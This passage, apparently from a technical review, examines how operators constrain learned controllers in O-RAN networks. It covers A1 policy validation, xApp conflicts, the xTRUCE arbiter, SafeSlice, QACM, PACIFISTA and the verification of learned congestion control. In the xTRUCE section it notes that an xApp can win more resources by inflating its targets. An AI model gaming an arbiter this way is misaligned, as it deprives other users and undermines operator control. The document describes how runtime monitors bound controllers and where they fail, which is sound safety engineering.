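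The policy is sent as JSON, a text format of named fields and values. The policy's type determines its schema, which lists the permitted fields and can set a range for each value. In the open-source near-real-time RIC, the A1 mediator checks the policy against the schema. For example, the schema for a rate-control type in O-RAN SC's *User Guide and APIs* accepts traffic classes numbered 1 to 256 and a measurement window of 15 to 300 seconds. The mediator would reject a window of 10 seconds, but it would accept 300 seconds even if the traffic class needed 15. The schema requires only the traffic class, and a separate field can turn enforcement off, so a policy that limits nothing can also pass.

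Under a second condition from ETSI, the near-real-time RIC accepts a policy only if it assesses the policy as enforceable, but the general principles set no test for this assessment.

The mediator then sends the policy to every xApp that has registered for its type. As O-RAN SC explains, xApps receive the policy without its schema, so developers must code the meaning of each field into the xApp. Two xApps from different vendors may receive the same policy and both start acting on it.

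A load-balancing xApp now has to bring cell 31 down to 80 per cent by a method it selects. It might send a command over E2 to shift the boundary at which phones move to cell 32. The base station acknowledges the command, but Li and colleagues treat this acknowledgement and a later change in the measurements as separate milestones. The base station may apply the new boundary correctly and the load may still stay above 80 per cent, because too few phones are near enough to cell 32 to move. The non-real-time RIC can detect this only from the measurements that arrive over O1.

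### What the platform checks and what it leaves to the xApp

Two of ETSI's examples contain mistakes that show the limits of a format check. One policy sets a guaranteed data rate of 1,000 but a maximum of 500. A schema can require both values to be numbers within a range, but the standard JSON schema language cannot compare one field with another. The other example is a load-balancing policy for a slice, a part of the network reserved for one kind of service. It measures usage with code 1, although the accompanying table allows only codes 5 to 8 when the scope includes a slice. A schema could catch that mistake if it included that condition. The examples are non-binding illustrations, but an rApp could make the same mistakes in a live network. Li and colleagues give other cases in which correctly formatted output is still wrong, for instance because it exceeds a shared quota or rests on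 contradictory observations.

Some policies use strict language. To steer phones between cells, an rApp can attach one of four words to a list of cells:

- SHALL: use the cell, even if the connection might drop.
- PREFER: favour the cell, even if another has a better signal, unless the connection might drop.
- AVOID: use the cell only if the connection might otherwise drop.
- FORBID: never use the cell.

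SHALL and FORBID give the operator firm control but may cause some calls to drop. A phone at the edge of a cell may lose its connection because the only other cell in range is on the FORBID list, when listing that cell under AVOID instead would have kept the call going.

A FORBID list is a command limit, so a separate component could enforce it by blocking any command that sends a phone to a listed cell. A slice policy can also set an outcome limit, such as the maximum packet delay of 5 milliseconds in one of ETSI's examples. The delay depends on traffic, radio conditions and what other xApps are doing, so checking commands alone would not enforce the limit.

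The energy-saving policy type combines a command limit with a measured condition. An rApp can list cells that must stay on, and can set a load above which no cell in the scope may start to save energy. With a threshold of 30 per cent, a cell at 45 per cent must stay fully active. ETSI recommends checking this condition when the measurements become available. If they arrive once a minute, a cell that was at 20 per cent at the last reading can power down without breaching the policy, even if a train full of passengers has since pushed its load above 30 per cent.

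ETSI makes the near-real-time RIC responsible for enforcing policies. In the open-source version, the mediator validates and delivers a policy, but O-RAN SC does not describe the mediator checking an xApp's later commands against it. An xApp that misinterpreted FORBID could therefore send a forbidden command, unless another component stopped it.

ETSI describes A1 policies as temporary goals for optimisation that are not critical to traffic and do not directly change the configuration. It does not intend them as the final safeguard, so an operator that needs a hard limit has to enforce it where the xApp cannot override it, such as in the base station or in a separate check on E2 commands.

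### Status reports, updates and lost connections

The near-real-time RIC reports a policy's status as enforced or not enforced. If the policy is not enforced, the RIC can give one of three reasons: the scope no longer applies, the statement no longer applies, or something else has changed. Once the near-real-time RIC has accepted a policy, the non-real-time RIC may treat it as enforced until it receives information to the contrary.

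The status of Cell 31's policy could remain "enforced" even if the policy failed and the cell stayed at 95 per cent, because ETSI excludes reports on fulfilment from A1. The non-real-time RIC therefore has to estimate fulfilment from O1 measurements. An rApp that treated the status as evidence of success would leave an ineffective policy in place.

Early open-source software gave even less feedback. According to O-RAN SC's comparison of the mediator with the 2019 specification, the mediator did not yet notify outside software when a status changed, so an rApp had to request the status.

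Some outcomes are also hard to measure in time. A video server, for example, detects poor playback too late for the network to adjust. ETSI therefore suggests that the near-real-time RIC predict video quality from network data, for example with a trained model. If the model's accuracy declines, an xApp that relies on it may miss its target while the predicted quality still looks good. An operator can check for this by comparing the predictions with the server's later measurements.

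Under requirements from an early O-RAN SC release, the non-real-time RIC may not update the same policy or setting for a given near-real-time RIC more than once a second. An xApp with a 10-millisecond loop can therefore complete 100 cycles between two versions of a policy. The limit does not prevent slower instability, since a faulty rApp could still switch cell 31's target between 60 and 80 per cent every second.

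The same requirements include a fallback that prevents drastic drops or swings in performance, such as a return to the previous policy or configuration. They do not define "drastic", so the operator has to choose a measure and a threshold. If the operator compares five-minute averages, users may have several minutes of poor service before the old policy returns. Restoring the old policy helps only if the new one caused the problem. If a vendor's update has made the xApp itself worse, the operator has to remove the xApp or reinstall its earlier version.

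The interface gives little sign of such an update. ETSI gives every policy type a version number and treats two versions as different types even if only the last digit differs. But the number covers only the policy's format, and new weights can change how the xApp responds to the same policy. O-RAN SC's requirements also call for A1 to deliver and update the models, but ETSI's 2025 volume on general principles lists no procedures for doing so. "Admitting and updating a vendor's controller" covers the checks an operator can make before installing a new version.

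When the near-real-time RIC restarts, it loses its A1 policies and runs on its stored default configuration. The management service monitors for restarts and restores consistency between its own policy list and the RIC. If only the open-source mediator crashes, less is lost, because it saves policies in a database and keeps only its queue of pending jobs in memory. It processes that queue every second. A badly timed crash could lose a request to create or delete a policy, but the rApp can safely resend it.

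A lost A1 connection has the opposite effect, because the near-real-time RIC continues to apply the policies it already has. Although ETSI calls policies temporary, the standard policy format has no field for an expiry time, and a policy applies until the non-real-time RIC deletes it. An energy-saving policy written for a quiet night could still be in force during the morning rush if the connection failed in between. The optional load threshold would then protect busy cells only if the rApp had included it.

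A policy deletion can fail even when the connection works. Under ETSI's rules, the non-real-time RIC treats a policy as deleted once it has sent the request, whether or not the near-real-time RIC accepts it, so the two RICs may have different records of which policies apply. The non-real-time RIC can find a leftover policy by requesting the near-real-time RIC's current list. If an rApp stops, the management service can remove its policies automatically, which returns the affected cells to their stored configuration.

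### Conflicts between xApps

Two xApps can each work as designed and still counteract each other. The O-RAN Alliance classifies these conflicts as direct, indirect or implicit, as Cinemre and colleagues explain.

In a direct conflict, two xApps send incompatible commands for the same setting. For example, one raises a cell's transmission power to reach phones at its edge, while the other lowers it to reduce interference with neighbouring cells. The platform can detect this by comparing the two commands.

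In an indirect conflict, xApps change different settings that affect the same result. For example, one xApp might balance load by adjusting the signal offset that determines when phones change cells, while another tilts the antenna to increase capacity. Both adjustments move the effective edge of the cell. The commands don't contradict each other, so the platform can detect the conflict only if it has information on how the offset and the tilt are related.

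In an implicit conflict, two xApps change different settings for different goals, and the connection between them may be hard to see. Cinemre and colleagues describe an energy-saving xApp that switches off radio units while another xApp needs capacity for a demanding slice. A similar conflict could arise in the earlier example if the energy-saving xApp prepares to shut down cell 32 because it is quiet, just as the load-balancing xApp moves phones there from cell 31. If the shutdown goes ahead, those phones may return to cell 31 and raise its load again.

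Testing each xApp before deployment does not rule out these conflicts. The O-RAN Alliance requires vendors to train and validate their models offline first, which can reveal a badly trained xApp but not how it will interact with another vendor's product that was absent from the test. Ten xApps form 45 possible pairs, not counting larger groups or different traffic conditions. Cinemre and colleagues simulated one xApp that set power and another that assigned radio resources, and found that two xApps may conflict in some conditions and coexist in others. A successful joint test in light traffic is therefore weak evidence that the same xApps will coexist in heavy traffic.

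The O-RAN Alliance has published a separate specification on detecting, resolving and avoiding conflicts. Belter and Głąbowski find that existing mechanisms mostly follow fixed rules, and that they may suppress one of the conflicting actions or restore an earlier configuration after performance has dropped. To suppress an action, somebody has to decide which xApp has priority. None of the nine A1 policy types can rank xApps, so an operator cannot express that choice in a standard policy. Restoring an earlier configuration requires no ranking, but it happens only after the conflict has affected users.

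The choice of method therefore remains open. Researchers have proposed fixed priorities, joint training, simulated copies of the network, and schedulers that choose which xApps may run. The next section examines an arbiter that checks commands before they reach the base station. Joint training is the least practical for an operator that buys from several vendors, because the vendors would have to train their products together. Every method requires a commercial decision about how much of one goal to give up for another, such as how much saved electricity justifies a slower connection.

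### Live networks and published evidence

Only operators' own statements, not standards or simulations, can establish which of them ran third-party rApps or xApps commercially in 2025 and 2026, and how much authority they gave those applications. An announcement that a network uses an rApp may mean that the rApp recommends settings for an engineer to apply, or that it creates policies and changes the configuration itself. Announcements about xApps can be similarly ambiguous because E2 separates measurement reports from control functions, and an xApp that only receives reports can advise but cannot change the base station. A useful announcement would therefore specify the interface on which the application can write and whether a person approves each change.

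Published research also provides limited support for claims about speed. Li and colleagues reviewed 139 groups of papers on software that interprets requests or chooses actions for network management. In 50 of them, the researchers claimed that their software was fast enough for a control loop or time budget, but only four of those 50 supported the claim with matching measurements. Only four of the 139 reported how often decisions met their deadlines.

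Tests with single requests can be especially misleading. In one of the review's own tests, software met a 10-second limit for every request that arrived alone, but for none when about five arrived each second, because decisions had to wait in a queue. The review concerns software that handles requests and intents, so its figures do not measure how often xApps are late. They do suggest that an operator should ask a vendor to measure the share of decisions that take effect on time at peak load, on the operator's own hardware and with the other xApps running.

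## xTRUCE: an arbiter between vendors' applications and the base station

An arbiter turns the requests of several controllers into one permitted command. The O-RAN Alliance reserves a place for one in the near-real-time RIC, but its specifications do not define which limits must always hold, which controller's goal takes priority in a conflict, or what the base station should receive if no decision is ready in time. *xTRUCE* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes an arbiter with a rule for each.

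xTRUCE is designed for xApps that run on large language models, which can produce requests that look sensible but are wrong. Its protection does not depend on how an xApp arrives at a request, so it would work the same way for any vendor's learned controller.

### Targets instead of commands

An xApp normally sends its commands to the base station over E2. Under xTRUCE it can only submit a proposal, which is a list of performance targets. A service-quality xApp might propose 3 megabits per second (Mbps) for a certain user, and an energy-saving xApp might propose a 53-watt limit for a cell. The proposal marks each target as hard or soft. The operator assigns every hard target to a priority class, and no xApp can change that ranking.

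A gateway checks who sent each proposal, whether the sender may set that kind of target, whether the format is right and whether the proposal is still valid. It discards any that fail. Proposals that pass can still be impossible to carry out or contradict each other, and the arbiter assumes nothing about their quality.

The arbiter works in fixed periods called epochs, which lasted 1 second in the simulations and 0.1 seconds in the radio test. In each epoch, it reads the state of the network, collects the latest valid proposals and computes one action for the base stations. The action sets each user's share of the spectrum and transmission power. Every few epochs, the arbiter can also change which cells are on and which cell serves each user.

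The arbiter never waits for an xApp. In the simulations, a proposal expired after two epochs unless the xApp renewed it. If a vendor's xApp crashes, or loses its connection to a language model in a remote data centre, its targets expire and the network keeps running under the operator's own limits. Updates from vendors don't change those limits either. But the gateway is a new interface, separate from A1 and E2, so vendors would have to rewrite any xApp that now issues commands directly.

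### The permitted set

Xia and colleagues sort all limits into three layers. Physical limits come first, such as the maximum power of a cell. Operator rules come next, such as a guaranteed data rate for protected users, and only the operator can change them. The xApps' targets come last, and the arbiter relaxes only these.

Let sₜ be the state of the network in epoch t, and let aₜ₋₁ be the action that the base stations carried out in the previous epoch. The permitted set is

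Hₜ = C_phys(sₜ) ∩ C_oper(sₜ, aₜ₋₁).

C_phys contains every action within the physical limits, C_oper contains every action within the operator's rules, and ∩ means that an action must be in both. The previous action matters because some rules limit how fast settings may change. In the simulations, a user's share of the spectrum could rise or fall by at most 0.25 per epoch, only one cell could switch on or off at a time, and at most three users could change cells. The xApps' proposals do not appear in the formula, so a faulty proposal cannot enlarge the set.

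A guaranteed data rate is an outcome limit, and the arbiter needs a model to convert it into a limit on actions. For one resource block, the rate R that a user receives is

R = x W log₂(1 + G p / (x (σ² + I))).

Here x is the share of the epoch for which the user has the block, W is the block's bandwidth and p is the average transmission power. G is the strength of the radio path, σ² is the noise and I is the interference from other cells. The arbiter adds up R over all blocks and permits only actions that give each protected user at least the guaranteed rate. The guarantee therefore depends on how accurately the arbiter measures G and I.

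### Which targets give way first

For each hard target, let ξ be the shortfall, the amount by which an action misses the target. It is zero if the action meets the target. The arbiter adds up the shortfalls in each priority class ℓ:

V_ℓ = Σ β ξ²

The weight β lets the operator make some targets in a class count more than others. Squaring the shortfalls makes one large shortfall count more than several small ones with the same total, so the arbiter tends to spread an unavoidable loss across the class.

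In stage 1, the arbiter searches the permitted set for the action with the lexicographically smallest list (V₁, V₂, …, V_L). It first minimizes V₁, then minimizes V₂ without increasing V₁, and so on down to class L. The arbiter therefore never accepts a loss in class 1 in exchange for an improvement in class 2, however large.

Several actions may tie, for example when all the hard targets fit. In stage 2, the arbiter chooses among them by minimising the squared shortfalls of the soft targets plus a penalty for changing the settings from the last epoch. A tolerance lets each class slightly exceed its stage 1 minimum.

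Suppose a cell has a capacity of 10, and the operator has promised 2 of it to one protected user. Faulty proposals would give that user 1 and everyone else 30. Proportional scaling multiplies both amounts by 10/31, which gives the protected user 0.32 and the rest 9.68. The total fits the capacity, but the protected user gets less than the operator promised.

Under xTRUCE, every action in the permitted set gives the protected user at least 2. Suppose the request for 1 is a hard target, the request for 30 is soft, and there is no penalty for change. Every permitted action meets the hard target, so stage 2 determines the allocation. It minimises (30 − y)², where y is what the others receive. The largest y that leaves 2 for the protected user is 8, so the arbiter allocates 2 to the protected user and 8 to the others.

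A much simpler rule that reserves 2 and scales the other requests to fit would give the same result. Priority classes matter when targets compete for what is left after the guarantees. Suppose the protected user's xApp asks for 3 in class 1, and another xApp asks for 9 for the other users in class 2. If both targets were in one class with equal weights, minimizing the sum of squares would allocate 2 and 8, leaving each target short by 1. With two classes, the arbiter allocates 3 and 7, so the whole shortfall of 2 falls on class 2.

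Within a class, an xApp can gain by exaggerating its target. If two xApps of equal weight each need 6 and both ask for 6, each receives 5. If one asks for 10, minimizing the sum of squares gives it 7 and the other 3. This doesn't threaten any physical limit or operator rule, but a vendor that inflates its targets leaves less for another vendor's customers. The operator could prevent this by capping the targets an xApp may request, or by putting the two xApps in separate classes.

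### Certificates and renegotiation

After each decision, the arbiter issues what Xia and colleagues call a conflict certificate. It lists how far the action fell short of each hard target and a shadow price for each limit that kept the action from meeting the targets. It also includes the epoch number, so that an old certificate cannot influence a later decision. The operator receives the whole certificate, but each xApp receives only the entries for its own targets.

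The price of a limit is the rate at which the stage 2 total would fall if the operator relaxed that limit slightly. In the first example, the others are short by 22, so the total is 22² = 484. Raising the capacity from 10 to 11 would reduce the total to 21² = 441. At a capacity of exactly 10, the price is 2 × 22 = 44 per unit. The guarantee of 2 has the same price, because lowering it slightly frees the same amount for the others. The paper proves that the prices are exact for its model of a mobile network if some permitted action gives every protected user more than the guaranteed rate. For optimisation problems with a less convenient mathematical form, the prices are only a rough guide.

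The team tested the certificates with two commercial language models. ChatGPT-5.6 Terra ran the service-quality xApp and first requested 20 Mbps. Claude Sonnet 5 ran the energy-saving xApp and first requested a cap of 50 watts per cell, although an active cell's circuits used 50 watts in this simulation before it transmitted anything. Each model had 16 rounds to revise its request, and the team ran the test 20 times with each kind of feedback.

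| Share of rounds with the target unmet | Certificate | Yes or no only | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.6 Terra, data rate | 24% | 79% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, energy | 29% | 82% | 96% |

In the median run, ChatGPT made an achievable request after one certificate and Claude within three. Claude had a brief setback because it set its cap at exactly the power used in the previous round, and ordinary fluctuations then pushed power use above it. An xApp can meet its target by asking for less, so the results show that certificates lead to realistic requests sooner, but not that users got better service.

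### When time runs out

The optimisation sometimes takes longer than the epoch allows. At the deadline, the arbiter sends the first available action from this list:

1. the newly optimised action, if the arbiter has finished and verified it;
2. a standby action, if this is an epoch for reconsidering the slow settings and the arbiter has verified an action for the best configuration it has evaluated so far;
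3. the previous action, if it is still in Hₜ under the latest measurements;
4. the baseline action.

The baseline action leaves cells and users as they are and uses the least transmission power that satisfies the physical limits and the operator's rules. It ignores the xApps. It has the same role as the fallback in Simplex, but instead of using a stored command, the arbiter has to solve a small optimisation problem in every epoch to find it. If the solver fails, the arbiter could lose the fallback too.

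After a timeout, the certificate's shortfall and price entries are empty, so the xApps have no new information to use in revising their requests.

### Simulations and a radio test

The main simulation had 4 cells and 20 users, and 3 protected users were each guaranteed 2 Mbps. The team ran it from 20 random seeds, the starting numbers that determine a run's random conditions. Four scripted xApps submitted proposals for service quality, energy, interference and load, and the team corrupted these proposals more often and more severely with each test. Each level of corruption had 600 epochs.

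The team compared xTRUCE with two simple schemes, Direct and Clipping. Direct converts each xApp's most demanding target directly into a command. Clipping does the same, then scales the commands down to fit the physical limits, as in the example with 0.32 and 9.68.

The radio test used one indoor cell and four 5G devices, one of which was guaranteed 0.5 Mbps. The arbiter ran beside an open-source near-real-time RIC and controlled an open-source base station over E2 for 540 epochs. Scripted xApps again sent corrupted proposals.

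| Violations | Direct | Clipping | xTRUCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation: epochs that broke a physical limit | 85–99% | 0% | 0% |
| Simulation: epochs that broke a guaranteed rate | 30–86% | 65–92% | 0% |
| Radio test: physically possible actions that broke the guaranteed rate | up to 24.7% | up to 9.4% | 0% |

Direct broke physical limits in 99 per cent of epochs even when the team corrupted nothing, so four xApps that each work as intended can together demand more than the equipment can provide. Clipping kept commands within those limits, but in simulation it broke the guarantees more often than Direct because scaling reduces a protected user's share along with everyone else's. Direct's lower rate of broken guarantees is not an advantage, since the equipment could not have carried out most of its commands.

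Both schemes ignore the operator's rules, so they are weak baselines. The comparison shows that an operator has to enforce a guarantee explicitly, but not that xTRUCE does better than a filter that reserves the guaranteed rates first and then scales the rest.

To isolate the effect of the priorities, the team also compared xTRUCE with a version that puts all targets in one class. They gave the protected users a target of 3 Mbps and raised the target for everyone else from 1.5 to 24 Mbps. Without priorities, the protected users fell short by up to about 0.1 Mbps, while with priorities their shortfall stayed near zero. The other users lost at most 0.7 Mbps because of the priorities, in a network so overloaded that they were already 21.7 Mbps short of their target. The priorities worked as intended, but in this test they improved the protected users' throughput by only about 3 per cent of its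 target.

The zero in the radio test refers to the actions the arbiter sent. The team measured once, beforehand, how much data one resource block delivers, and used that figure to convert the guaranteed rate into a number of blocks. The arbiter always assigned enough blocks by that measure, but the same number would deliver less if the signal weakened. The test also left out power control because the software that carried the commands had no command for it.

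In the radio test, arbitration took a median of 13.3 milliseconds per epoch. Reading the state took at most 0.4 milliseconds and sending the action at most 2.4. Of the 540 calls to the arbiter, 58 (10.7 per cent) missed the 100-millisecond deadline. Another 33 finished on time but without a verified optimised action. The arbiter therefore relied on the rest of its list in 91 epochs, about one in six, and never sent a late or unverified result.

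The limits held in those epochs, but the operator lost some of the optimisation it wanted from the xApps. Such epochs are more common in larger networks. In a separate simulation with 1-second epochs, the arbiter had a new optimised action in every epoch for one cell with 5 users, but in only 71 per cent of epochs for six cells with 30 users. The arbiter also could not serve the fastest xApps on the test hardware, because the median decision alone takes longer than a 10-millisecond loop.

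### How far the proof of safety reaches

Xia and colleagues call xTRUCE provably safe, arguing that every action on the arbiter's list belongs to the permitted set. The arbiter verifies the optimised and standby actions before sending them and checks the previous action again. The baseline action belongs to the set because the paper assumes that a certified baseline exists in every epoch. The paper's two theorems concern the order in which targets give way and the accuracy of the prices, and neither proves that a baseline exists.

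Radio conditions can make the assumption false. Suppose a protected user has 20 per cent of a cell's spectrum and walks behind a building, where meeting the guaranteed rate at the same power would take 60 per cent. The rule on changes allows the share to rise by at most 25 percentage points, to 45 per cent. If the arbiter cannot make up the difference with more power, no action satisfies all the rules in that epoch, so the permitted set is empty. The arbiter's list has nothing after the baseline, so the operator would have to decide in advance which of its own rules to relax first.

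xTRUCE checks only the current epoch, so it can permit an action that leaves no permitted action for the next epoch. A Simplex monitor avoids this by keeping the system in the recoverable region.

The simulations could not measure how often this happens, because the team kept only seeds for which the equipment could physically provide the guaranteed rates. The paper does not report how many seeds the team rejected. Screening is reasonable for testing whether faulty proposals can break a guarantee that the network is able to keep. But the zeros in the table do not apply to a network that cannot keep its guarantees, which is when an operator would most need to know what the arbiter does.

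The proof shows that if the measurements and the rate formula are accurate, and some permitted action exists, no proposal from any xApp can make the arbiter send a forbidden action. This guarantee is valuable to an operator worried about vendors' software, but it does not cover bad weather, failed equipment or too many protected users in one cell.

### SafeSlice, QACM and PACIFISTA

xTRUCE computes data rates from a formula. Delay is harder to compute because it depends on queues and bursts of traffic, so Nagib, Abou-Zeid and Hassanein (2025), in *SafeSlice*, train a second model to predict it. Their design protects the network from a single learned controller, which divides a base station's capacity among slices for video, voice and virtual-reality games every 100 milliseconds. When the model predicts that a proposed division a would exceed a delay limit, a safety layer replaces it with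 the nearest division a′ that solves

minimise ½‖a′ − a‖² subject to Ĉᵢ(κ, a′) ≤ ωᵢ for every slice i.

Here κ is each slice's share of the recent traffic, Ĉᵢ is the predicted average delay in slice i and ωᵢ is the limit on that delay. This is the projection method from the first section, with a learned model used to predict which divisions are safe. The controller chose the original division partly to save capacity, and the nearest safe division is likely to use about the same amount.

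In simulations with recorded traffic from real games, the safety layer reduced violations of the delay limit by up to 93.24 per cent compared with other learned controllers. One of those controllers was trained with the same penalty for delay but had no safety layer, and it broke the long-term limit in all four kinds of test. A vendor's assurance that it trained a controller to respect a limit is therefore weak evidence that the controller will do so. However, the safety layer used more capacity than the controller trained with only the penalty.

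SafeSlice's protection depends on the accuracy of its predictions. The model's typical error was 4.42 milliseconds, for delays between 0 and 50. If an operator subtracted one typical error as a safety margin, a 10-millisecond limit would become a workable 5.58 milliseconds, but a 5-millisecond limit would become only 0.58. The results were weaker with the 5-millisecond limit than with the 10-millisecond one, and Nagib and colleagues suggest prediction error as one possible reason. They also report that a perfect predictor would have performed about the same overall, but they did not publish those results. The published algorithm has no instruction for when every division fails the check, whereas xTRUCE has a baseline.

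SafeSlice handles one controller, so it cannot resolve a conflict between two. *QACM* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2024) addresses the case in which several xApps require different values for the same setting. It chooses a value at which as many xApps as possible reach their minimum service quality. Suppose one xApp needs a transmission power of at least 6, another at least 5, and a third no more than 3. A value of 6 satisfies two of them, while a compromise of 4.5, halfway between 6 and 3, would satisfy none.

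The team's earlier methods used game theory to maximise the overall benefit to the xApps, which could leave many of them below their minimum. In a model with five xApps, QACM kept more xApps above their minimum than the earlier methods did, both with and without priorities. The xApps do not have to share data or train together, which suits an operator that buys from competing vendors. However, QACM has no equivalent of xTRUCE's permitted set. It treats a guaranteed service as one requirement among others, so it could sacrifice that service to satisfy two less important xApps unless the operator gives the service enough weight.

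QACM also has to predict how each setting will affect performance. *PACIFISTA* (Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a weakness because network conditions are complex and change quickly, and notes that the evidence for QACM comes from simulations with a simplified model. Its own framework looks for conflicts before the operator installs an xApp.

PACIFISTA runs each application alone in a test environment, under different numbers of users, signal qualities and traffic loads, and records which settings it chooses and what performance results. It then builds a graph that links settings to the performance measures they affect. Two applications may conflict if they control different settings that affect the same measure. To estimate how severe the conflict would be, PACIFISTA compares the applications' statistical profiles. Cinemre and colleagues describe one of its tests,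 the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If an energy-saving xApp assigns 5 resource blocks or fewer in 90 per cent of cases and a throughput xApp does so in 10 per cent, the gap at that point is 0.8, which indicates a severe conflict. The operator sets a threshold above which the framework blocks or removes an application.

The team ran real xApps on Colosseum, an emulator of wireless networks. A throughput xApp alone delivered a median of about 4 Mbps, and an energy-saving xApp alone used about 5 of 50 resource blocks. When both ran together, block assignments swung back and forth. Throughput was about half what the throughput xApp delivered alone, and the network used more blocks than with the energy-saving xApp alone. Even xApps with similar goals could reduce users' throughput by 16 per cent when run together.

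Of these designs, only profiling gives an operator evidence about a vendor's product before it runs on the live network. Profiling also takes a lot of work, and Cinemre and colleagues consider the main difficulty to be building profiles for every application across many conditions and combinations. A vendor's update would make the old profile unreliable. Wadud and colleagues object that PACIFISTA can identify two xApps that should not run together but provides no method for adjusting a contested setting so that both can stay. An operator could use profiles to decide which xApps to admit and an arbiter to control them once admitted. Xia's team did not test xTRUCE against SafeSlice, QACM or PACIFISTA, so there is no published ranking of the four.

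### Control loops the arbiter cannot see

xTRUCE resolves conflicts among the xApps in one near-real-time RIC. Wadud and colleagues point out that conflicts also arise between neighbouring RICs and between the fast and the slow RIC. For instance, an rApp may switch off a base station while an xApp is adjusting its power. Neighbouring cells are a problem for the rate formula as well, since the arbiter treats the interference measured in the last epoch as constant. In the simulations it left a margin for the largest increase that its own rule on power changes allowed. A neighbouring cell under another arbiter need not follow that rule.

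The mobile network also depends on systems outside the radio part. Belter and Głąbowski describe separate controllers for radio, the transport links between sites, cloud computing and service quality, which share resources but have different objectives. Suppose a cloud controller moves a video server to a cheaper data centre whose transport link can carry only 1 Mbps for a protected user. The arbiter still reserves enough radio capacity for the guaranteed 2 Mbps and satisfies every rule in its permitted set, but the user receives half of what the operator promised. The base station's queue for that user stays short, so the arbiter cannot distinguish this case from a user who wants little data.

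An approval can also become outdated before the command takes effect, a risk described in the first section. In one of the review's examples, an energy controller gets approval to switch off a carrier (one of the frequency bands a cell transmits on) because traffic is low. Before the carrier is switched off, another controller predicts a rise in traffic and requests more capacity. Both decisions were sensible at the time, and checking either one alone would reveal no fault.

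Belter and Głąbowski therefore propose an assurance layer that covers all the controllers. It would store each decision d as an action a together with the assumptions α and the dependencies δ behind it, and the decision would be valid at time t only if

Valid(d, t) = State(t) ⊨ α ∧ Dependencies(t) ≈ δ.

In words, the present state must satisfy the assumptions, and the dependencies must be roughly as they were at the time of the decision. A vendor's learned controller might not expose its assumptions, so the layer would record the conditions when the decision is made and treat the approval as valid only while those conditions hold. In the carrier example, the layer could delay or reject the command, lower the carrier's power instead of switching the carrier off, or switch the carrier back on if the command had already taken effect.

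Such a layer would have to share the time that each control loop already uses. By xTRUCE's figures from the radio test, measurement, arbitration and delivery leave about 84 milliseconds of the median 100-millisecond epoch, but they leave no time in one epoch in nine or ten. The layer would also have to check many pairs of controllers, although it could skip pairs that share no resources.

The review proposes the layer as a concept, without experiments. The hardest part may be ranking the objectives, which xTRUCE assumes has already been done. An operator can rank data rates above energy use within its radio network, but Belter and Głąbowski leave open how to set priorities between controllers whose objectives have no common measure, such as radio capacity and the cost of cloud computing.

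## Learned congestion control: proving limits before deployment

An arbiter or a Simplex monitor checks a learned controller's commands while the controller runs. In neural-network verification, engineers try to prove before deployment that the trained network obeys a rule for every input in a stated range. Researchers have often tried this on congestion control, the task of deciding how fast a sender may put data on a shared network.

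### Small networks and simple rules

When computers send data faster than a link can carry it, the excess waits in a buffer, which adds delay. Once the buffer is full, the network discards packets, the units in which data travels. Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, warn that senders that don't limit their rates can cause poor service and even global outages. Each sender sets its own rate, without a central controller, based on the delays and losses it observes. It usually does this by adjusting a congestion window, the amount of unacknowledged data it may have in transit. With a window of 100 packets and a round trip of 50 milliseconds, a sender can transmit 2,000 packets a second.

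Engineers wrote the conventional congestion control rules by hand. Cubic, a common version of the internet's transmission protocol TCP, treats lost packets as the main sign of congestion, while a version called Vegas uses delay. Researchers have also trained neural networks to control congestion, and these networks are unusually small. *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) reports that a congestion controller called Aurora has 48 neurons. Verification tools at the time could handle tens of thousands at most.

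The inputs also make limits easier to write, because engineers chose them and know what they mean. One sentence is enough to state that the controller must not slow down when no packets are being lost and the delay is near its minimum. Nobody could write a comparable rule about the pixels in an image recogniser's input.

### Aurora and Orca

*Internet Congestion Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced Aurora, whose fast control loop is a neural network. The neural network uses recent measurements to raise, keep or lower the sending rate, with no conventional controller beneath it.

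Abbasloo, Yen and Chao (2020), in *Classic Meets Modern*, objected that replacing conventional methods entirely brings overhead, unreliable training and low performance in unfamiliar networks. Their design, Orca, keeps Cubic for the fast adjustments and adds a slower learned layer. At regular intervals, this layer reads averages of throughput, loss and delay and corrects Cubic's window. Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *C3*, give the rule as

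W = 2²ᵃ × W_Cubic, with a between −1 and 1,

where a is the learned layer's output and W is the window the sender uses. At a = −1 the window is a quarter of what Cubic suggests, and at a = 1 it is four times as large. If Cubic suggests 100 packets, Orca must choose between 25 and 400.

The formula is a command limit that new weights cannot widen unless an update also changes the formula. Setting a to zero restores plain Cubic, so a fallback is always available. An operator would have to add both the limit and the fallback to Aurora.

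Orca's limit is wide, however, and Yang and colleagues show how badly the learned layer can behave within it. On one simulated link with plenty of free capacity, Cubic suggested a window of more than 100 packets, but Orca repeatedly cut it to less than 50 and left most of the capacity unused. When they added random errors of up to 5 per cent to the measured delay on another link, Orca kept its window small even when the delay was low. All these commands were within the permitted range, so preventing them requires a rule about which values of *a* the learned layer may choose in which conditions.

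### A proof or a counterexample

Most of the networks in these studies compute weighted sums of their inputs and apply the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. A verification query consists of the network, a range of inputs and a description of the forbidden outputs. The tool searches the range for an input that produces a forbidden output. If it finds one, engineers can run and study that counterexample. If it proves that none exists, the network never produces a forbidden output for any input in the range. The tool may also run out of time without an answer. Ordinary tests can find counterexamples too, but they cannot prove that none exist because they cannot try all of the infinitely many inputs.

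Take a network with two inputs, x and y, each between 0 and 1, and the output

ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(x + y − 1).

Suppose the output must never exceed 1.5. Interval arithmetic is the quick way to check this, and it tracks only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. Both x − y and x + y − 1 lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, and their sum lies between 0 and 2. Since 2 is more than 1.5, the method cannot prove that the output stays within the limit.

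The rule is nevertheless true. When both ReLUs are positive, y cancels out and the output is 2x − 1, which is at most 1. When only one is positive, the output is x − y or x + y − 1, and neither can exceed 1. The true maximum is therefore 1. The interval method overestimates it because it does not account for both ReLUs using the same y. The first ReLU reaches 1 only at y = 0, and the second only at y = 1.

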